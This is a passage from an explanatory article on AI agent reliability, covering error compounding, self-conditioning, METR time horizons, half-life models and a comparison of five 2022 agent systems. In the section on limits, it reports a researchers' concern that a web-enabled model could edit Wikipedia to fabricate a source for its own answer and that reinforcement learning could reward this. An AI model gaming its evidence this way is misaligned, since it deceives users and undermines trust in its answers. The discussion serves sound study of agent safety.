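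All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If per-turn accuracy were constant, it would have to be below about 95.5%, so accuracy must have fallen after the first turn.

Long inputs alone could have caused the decline, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to isolate the effect of past mistakes. With a completely correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which showed that length mattered. But the more wrong answers they inserted, the lower the accuracy fell. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that the model continues the pattern in its context, including a pattern of errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled 100 correct turns almost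 perfectly, but wrong answers in the record still lowered their accuracy.

Qwen3's "thinking" versions, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling a model to check its earlier answers sometimes helped at first, but the checks used up its context and introduced new arithmetic errors. Deleting older turns worked well, but only because the running total contains everything the model needs. It wouldn't be safe for an agent searching a house, which has to remember which cupboards it has opened.

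The researchers measured how much a model could do in one turn by finding the longest list of words it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six when they had to answer directly. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the simple formula, 120 steps correspond to 99.8% accuracy per step and 2,176 to 99.99%, so a difference of about 0.2 percentage points per step lets a model complete a task 18 times as long.

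Adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues also read failed trajectories that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that 48% of the failures in ALFWorld and 33% of those in WebShop resembled self-conditioning, such as repeatedly rewording a search. These labels require judgement, and the trajectories aren't from ReAct, but the pattern is similar to ReAct's loops.

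### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long humans take instead of by the number of steps. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed by human experts, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The estimates come from over a hundred tasks, mostly in software.

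AI Directory, a website that summarises METR's chart, puts the best models of late 2022 at about 30 seconds. This figure is second-hand, and models of that period were not built for METR's tasks. METR (2026) left GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 out of a new version of its test, partly because they would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The 30-second figure also doesn't apply to WebGPT, which was specially trained to produce answers that took its demonstrators about 15 minutes.

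In the same release, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, before a correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR then put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours. The 12-hour figure is therefore the latest of these within the range METR considered measurable.

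A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people 12 hours, so the figure doesn't mean that it can work unsupervised for that long. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

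The tasks also favour work that a program can score. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that agents in those companies handle much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests.

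### Does an agent have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the simple model to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two.

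The model predicts that the 80% success horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, or 25% as long. Ord considered the difference from the predicted 32% to be within the margin of error. For the 99% horizon, the model predicts about 51 seconds.

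People succeeded at long tasks more often than a constant half-life would predict. Their success rate was about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and above 20% on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the predicted success rate would be only 0.4%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the data mixed people of different ability.

In February 2026, he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that used a more flexible curve,

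S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

where λ sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. AI agents had a k of about 0.6, and people about 0.37. At k = 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes would have a 99% horizon of only about 3 seconds. Another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the flexible curve does. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain".

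The average failure rate per step can fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. In the earlier example, half the tasks have a 1% failure rate per step and half have 13%, so the average is 7% at the first step. After ten steps, most of the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, and the average has dropped to 3.6%, although the rate hasn't changed within any task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations, but that repeated runs might. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its one-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if the tasks are all equally hard, but 50% of the time if the agent always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Using repeated runs, Zhao found no clear case of a failure rate that falls within a task. For the five strongest models in METR's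 older data, the results pointed to a rising rate, but in the newer data this depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and an apparent rise could simply mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need.

### What remains of the formula

The most lasting point is that when every step of a long task has to be right, small differences in reliability per step become large differences in the share of tasks completed. To complete 90% of 50-step tasks, an agent can leave an uncorrected error in only about 0.2% of its steps. If it repairs 72% of its errors, as in the earlier example, it can make errors in about 0.75% of its steps.

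No single fixed p describes an agent, because the rate depends on the task, the kind of step and the errors already in the context. A forecast for 50 steps based on a ten-step test can therefore be too high or too low, and testing the longer task directly is safer. Agents seem to have become better at recovering from errors since 2022. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked.

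## What the systems had in common, and how far they were from working alone

The five systems differed in how much people decided or prepared for them, and in whether their mistakes could be undone:

| | WebGPT | SayCan | Gato | ACT-1 | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions available | Ten browser commands | Menu of skills for picking up, putting down and finding things | Button presses, motor commands, text | Clicking, typing and scrolling on a web page | Three Wikipedia actions; household commands; searching and clicking in a shop |
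| Who supplied them | The researchers | The researchers, who also trained or programmed the skills | Makers of the games, simulators and robot | Whoever built the website | The researchers for Wikipedia; makers of the two simulators |
| What people prepared | About 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons | 17 exemplars, 68,000 robot demonstrations, object locations | Recordings of specialist agents; a demonstration to identify each task | Not disclosed | One to six exemplars per prompt |
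| Who set the goal | The person asking | The person asking | The researchers | The user | The benchmark |
| What ended an episode | A command, 100 actions or enough quotations | Choosing "done" | The end of the game or a time limit | Not disclosed | An answer, a purchase, a reached goal or a step limit |
| Could a mistake be undone? | Yes, while browsing | Sometimes: a dropped can, but not a spill | Yes, by starting again | Not always | Usually, but a purchase was final |
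| Who judged success | Contractors | Three raters per case | Mostly game and simulator scores | No published judgement | Reference answers and software |

### Few choices and little harm

In WebGPT, SayCan and ReAct, the model chose among a few kinds of action that people had built in advance, although WebGPT and ReAct could write any search term. Most of the actions could do no lasting damage.

Some of these limits were deliberate safety measures. WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. Nakano and colleagues write that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model happened upon it. They thought WebGPT was far too weak to get around its limits. They wanted developers of more capable models to meet a higher burden of proof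 before giving the models web access, even during training.

Yao and colleagues warn that an agent connected to the web or a physical environment might look up private information or take harmful actions. They reduced the risk by limiting ReAct to Wikipedia and WebShop, where it couldn't edit articles or make real purchases.

These limits made the experiments safer, but they also mean that the results provide very little evidence about whether the agents would act with restraint. For example, an experiment can't test whether an agent would spend money carefully if the agent has none to spend.

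SayCan's menu gave less protection because the robot moved real objects. Ahn and colleagues had raters mark episodes in which the robot hit its surroundings or disturbed objects unrelated to the task, and left these out of the training data. In the main tests, however, the raters judged only whether the robot had achieved the task, so a robot that delivered the sponge but knocked over a cup on the way could have passed.

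Gato is an exception because it chose motor commands and button presses directly, without a menu of skills. Its surroundings limited the harm instead, since losing an Atari game harms no one and the real robot arm only moved plastic blocks around a small workspace.

ACT-1 is the clearest exception, since it worked on the open web and could change customer records and send messages. It had the most freedom of these systems to do damage, and the least published evidence about it. Adept acknowledged that such systems could cause harm if people misused them or if they didn't follow users' preferences, and planned to rely on human feedback and a gradual release.

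The amount of human preparation varied a lot. Yao and colleagues criticise WebGPT for relying on expensive human feedback and call ReAct's approach much cheaper. Their own work was cheaper, but ReAct also used household commands and software for recognising completed tasks that ALFWorld's makers had already written. Anyone using ReAct in a new setting would have to supply both.

### What reliable autonomy requires

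An agent has reliable autonomy on a kind of task if people can leave it to do that task without watching. This takes three things:

1. **A success rate suited to the cost of failure.** A wrong film recommendation matters less than a wrong payment.
2. **Notice of its own failures.** The agent stops, asks for help or reports the problem before the failure does harm.
3. **Performance outside the test conditions.** The success rate holds up with new users, rooms, websites and wordings.

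A made-up example shows how these depend on each other. Suppose that a kitchen robot saves its user 5 minutes when it succeeds, and that a failure it doesn't notice costs 20 minutes of cleaning. With SayCan's 74% success rate in the mock kitchen, the average gain per request is

0.74 × 5 − 0.26 × 20 = −1.5 minutes

so the user would be better off without the robot. To break even, it would have to succeed more than 20 / (5 + 20) = 80% of the time. Alternatively, it could notice half of its failures in time and hand those tasks back at no cost. The average gain would then be 0.74 × 5 − 0.13 × 20 = 1.1 minutes. But at the 60% success rate of the real kitchen, even that robot would lose its user a minute per request.

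| System | Success rate suited to the cost of failure | Notice of its own failures | Outside the test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Preferences and truthfulness measured, but not the cost of errors | Not measured | Weaker than people on trick questions |
| SayCan | Too low for unwatched work unless failures are cheap | Not measured | Tested in one real kitchen that closely matched the mock one |
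| Gato | Adequate for games; about half of attempts succeeded with unseen blocks | Not measured | New tasks required fine-tuning |
| ACT-1 | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| ReAct | Too low for unwatched shopping; 60% of purchases missed a requirement | Not measured directly | New rooms and requests, but familiar task types |

On this evidence, none of the five systems met all three requirements. The biggest gap is in the second requirement, because no group reported how often its system recognised that it had failed.

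In SayCan, the robot ended with "done" both when it had finished the task and when it was stuck, so a user in another room wouldn't know which had happened. Ahn and colleagues had given "done" a small fixed affordance score so that the robot would stop when no skill was feasible.

When ReAct ran out of steps, the failure was visible, so the frequency of such cases gives a rough estimate of how many of its failures were visible. On HotpotQA, it ran out of steps on between 8% and about 23% of all questions, while exact match counted 73% as wrong. Between a tenth and a third of the recorded failures were therefore visible. On FEVER, the share was only about one in 20. In the other failures, ReAct submitted a wrong answer as if it were right.

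Researchers could have measured this at the time, as GopherCite's developers did when they let it decline questions.

### When checking costs more than it saves

If an agent can't be trusted alone, a person can check each result and redo the failures. Let T be the time a person needs for the task, c the time needed to check one attempt and p the success rate. The agent saves time if

c + (1 − p) × T < T, or c < p × T

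At a success rate of 74%, checking must therefore take less than 74% as long as doing the task. For 100 requests that would each take a person 5 minutes, or 500 minutes in total, the result is:

| Time to check one attempt | Checking | Redoing 26 failures | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 25 minutes | 130 minutes | 345 minutes |
| 1 minute | 100 minutes | 130 minutes | 270 minutes |
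| 3 minutes | 300 minutes | 130 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 3.7 minutes | 370 minutes | 130 minutes | None |
| 5 minutes | 500 minutes | 130 minutes | 130 minutes lost |

This favours tasks whose results are easy to see. A user can tell in seconds whether the robot has brought a sponge. But if the user has to follow the robot to make sure it doesn't break anything, checking takes as long as the whole run, and the user loses time if the run takes more than 3.7 minutes.

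If each failure also leaves a mess that takes 10 minutes to clean up, the time limit for the check falls to 0.74 × 5 − 0.26 × 10 = 1.1 minutes. At a success rate of 60%, the same calculation gives −1 minute, so using the robot would waste time even if checking were instant.

One person can supervise several agents at once, which reduces the human time each agent requires. When Ahn and colleagues tested individual skills in the mock kitchen, an operator watched several robots, recorded each success or failure and reset the scene when necessary. This works if the robots rarely need help at the same time.

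Research is harder to check than fetching. The people who demonstrated the task for WebGPT took about 15 minutes to answer a question. If checking an answer carefully took 10 minutes, WebGPT would save time only if more than two-thirds of its answers were good enough to keep. We can't tell from the preference rates whether that many were.

### Did the scores overstate or understate the models?

Some of the scores overstated the systems' abilities. ReAct's best result on household tasks came from trying six sets of prompts and picking the one that scored highest on the test games. Most of the systems also worked in settings that resembled their training data or the examples they were given.

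*AgentRefine* (2025) shows that a large gain in a familiar text world needn't carry over to another. The paper compares newer, small models on several environments, allowing each to retry after failures. A Llama model without special agent training completed 41.2% of the ALFWorld games, while AgentGym, which had trained on ALFWorld data, completed 86.5%. But on a set of formal planning problems, the Llama model solved 10.0% and AgentGym 1.7%, and on a collection of text adventures the rates were 5.0% and 0%. These low percentages may reflect only a few tasks, so they don't prove that the training did harm.

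In other respects, the scores of 2022 understated what the models could do. Ahn and colleagues tested how many exemplars SayCan's language model needed, using 50 instructions and a program that imitated the affordance scores. With no exemplars, the model produced a correct plan ending in "done" for only 10% of the instructions, but the rate was just over 50% when the plan didn't have to end properly. It produced complete plans for 64% with one exemplar, 82% with four and 88% with all 17. A researcher who had tested it only without exemplars might have concluded that it could hardly plan, when much of the problem was that it failed to end its plans properly.

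*Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023) improved ReAct by letting it learn from failed games without changing the model's weights. When a simple rule detects that an attempt is going badly, the agent writes a note about what went wrong, then restarts the game with the note in its memory. ReAct with these notes completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld games, or 97%, over 12 consecutive trials. The largest improvement came between the first two trials.

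That was 22 percentage points more than the comparison agent, which implies a rate of about 75% without the notes. The comparison agent could also restart after failures, so the notes themselves seem to have helped. Restarts alone helped much less than they would have if each attempt were independent. An agent with a 57% chance of winning each game on each attempt, ReAct's average in 2022, would win practically all of them within 12 independent attempts. The rate of about 75% suggests that the comparison agent kept failing the same games for the same reasons.

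The 97% counts a game as won if any of the trials succeeded, so it isn't comparable with ReAct's single-attempt scores of 57% and 71%. The method also needs an environment that can be reset and a way to detect a failing attempt. *Re-ReST* (2024), which trains agents on their own attempts, has the agent reflect if it has received the same response to an action over three cycles or has taken more than 30 actions, a rule that would be easy to apply elsewhere.

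Fine-tuning also got more out of language models, as it did for GPT-2 in ALFWorld and for the smaller PaLM models on HotpotQA.

Later results with newer models are consistent with this. In *Re-ReST*, self-training raised a Llama model's success on unseen household games from 8.9% to 37.3%. The agent had no successful examples to copy and learned only from whether its own attempts had worked. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports success rates of 78% to 81% after behaviour cloning on 21,031 expert actions, and 82% to 86% with a method that also trains the model on its own explanations of the right choices. Both ranges are below the fine-tuned GPT-2's 95%, although the test set-ups may differ.

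Gato's scores also understated what its design could achieve on a narrower job. Reed and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth of Gato's size, only on Meta-World's tasks with a simulated robot arm. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on average across all 50 tasks. Gato reached 90% of the specialists' score on only 3 of the 45 Meta-World tasks it had trained on. The two measures differ, but Gato clearly lost some skill by covering so many kinds of task.

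The 2022 scores are therefore best read as lower bounds on what the models could do with more preparation. The systems were further from working alone than the improved scores suggest, because the improvements relied on more human examples, training in the same environment or repeated attempts.

### Hopes and doubts in 2022

The developers were optimistic about the future of these systems. Ahn and colleagues called it "particularly exciting" that improving the language model had improved the robot, and hoped that language modeling and robotics would advance together. Adept expected people to hand over the routine parts of their computer work and concentrate on harder problems.

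The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary on Adept was also partly enthusiastic. It described SayCan as one of the first systems to connect the latest AI with the physical world, and suggested ACT-1 could spare people from having to learn Excel or Photoshop. But it argued that this depended on ACT-1 working perfectly, and that without enough reliability it would be "a very expensive tool that can only do tasks we can also do". People already rely on many things they can't check, such as aircraft, but the commentary argued that engineers build those to a standard of reliability that deep learning hadn't reached.

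That verdict is a little too harsh, because a tool that does a familiar task can still save time if checking is quick.

The same commentary raised the problem of ambiguous requests. A person asked to find a house in Houston would understand that the buyer's reasons for wanting one affect which house is suitable. ACT-1 had only the typed sentence, so the commentary expected it to guess or give up when a request was unclear. Adept wrote that it expected future versions of ACT-1 to ask for clarification, which Inner Monologue's robot could already do.

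A reader who worked in business software replied that the demos were "slick" but that there was no further evidence of what ACT-1 could do. He still thought it might be useful, because a few operations, such as highlighting cells or adding a profit column, probably make up most of what people do in spreadsheets. An agent that handled only those could save a lot of work. This goal is much more modest than doing anything a person can do on a computer, and it would have been easier to test. Adept could have run each of the most common operations 100 times on different spreadsheets. Even 100 successes out of 100 would have shown only that the failure rate for that operation was probably below 3%.
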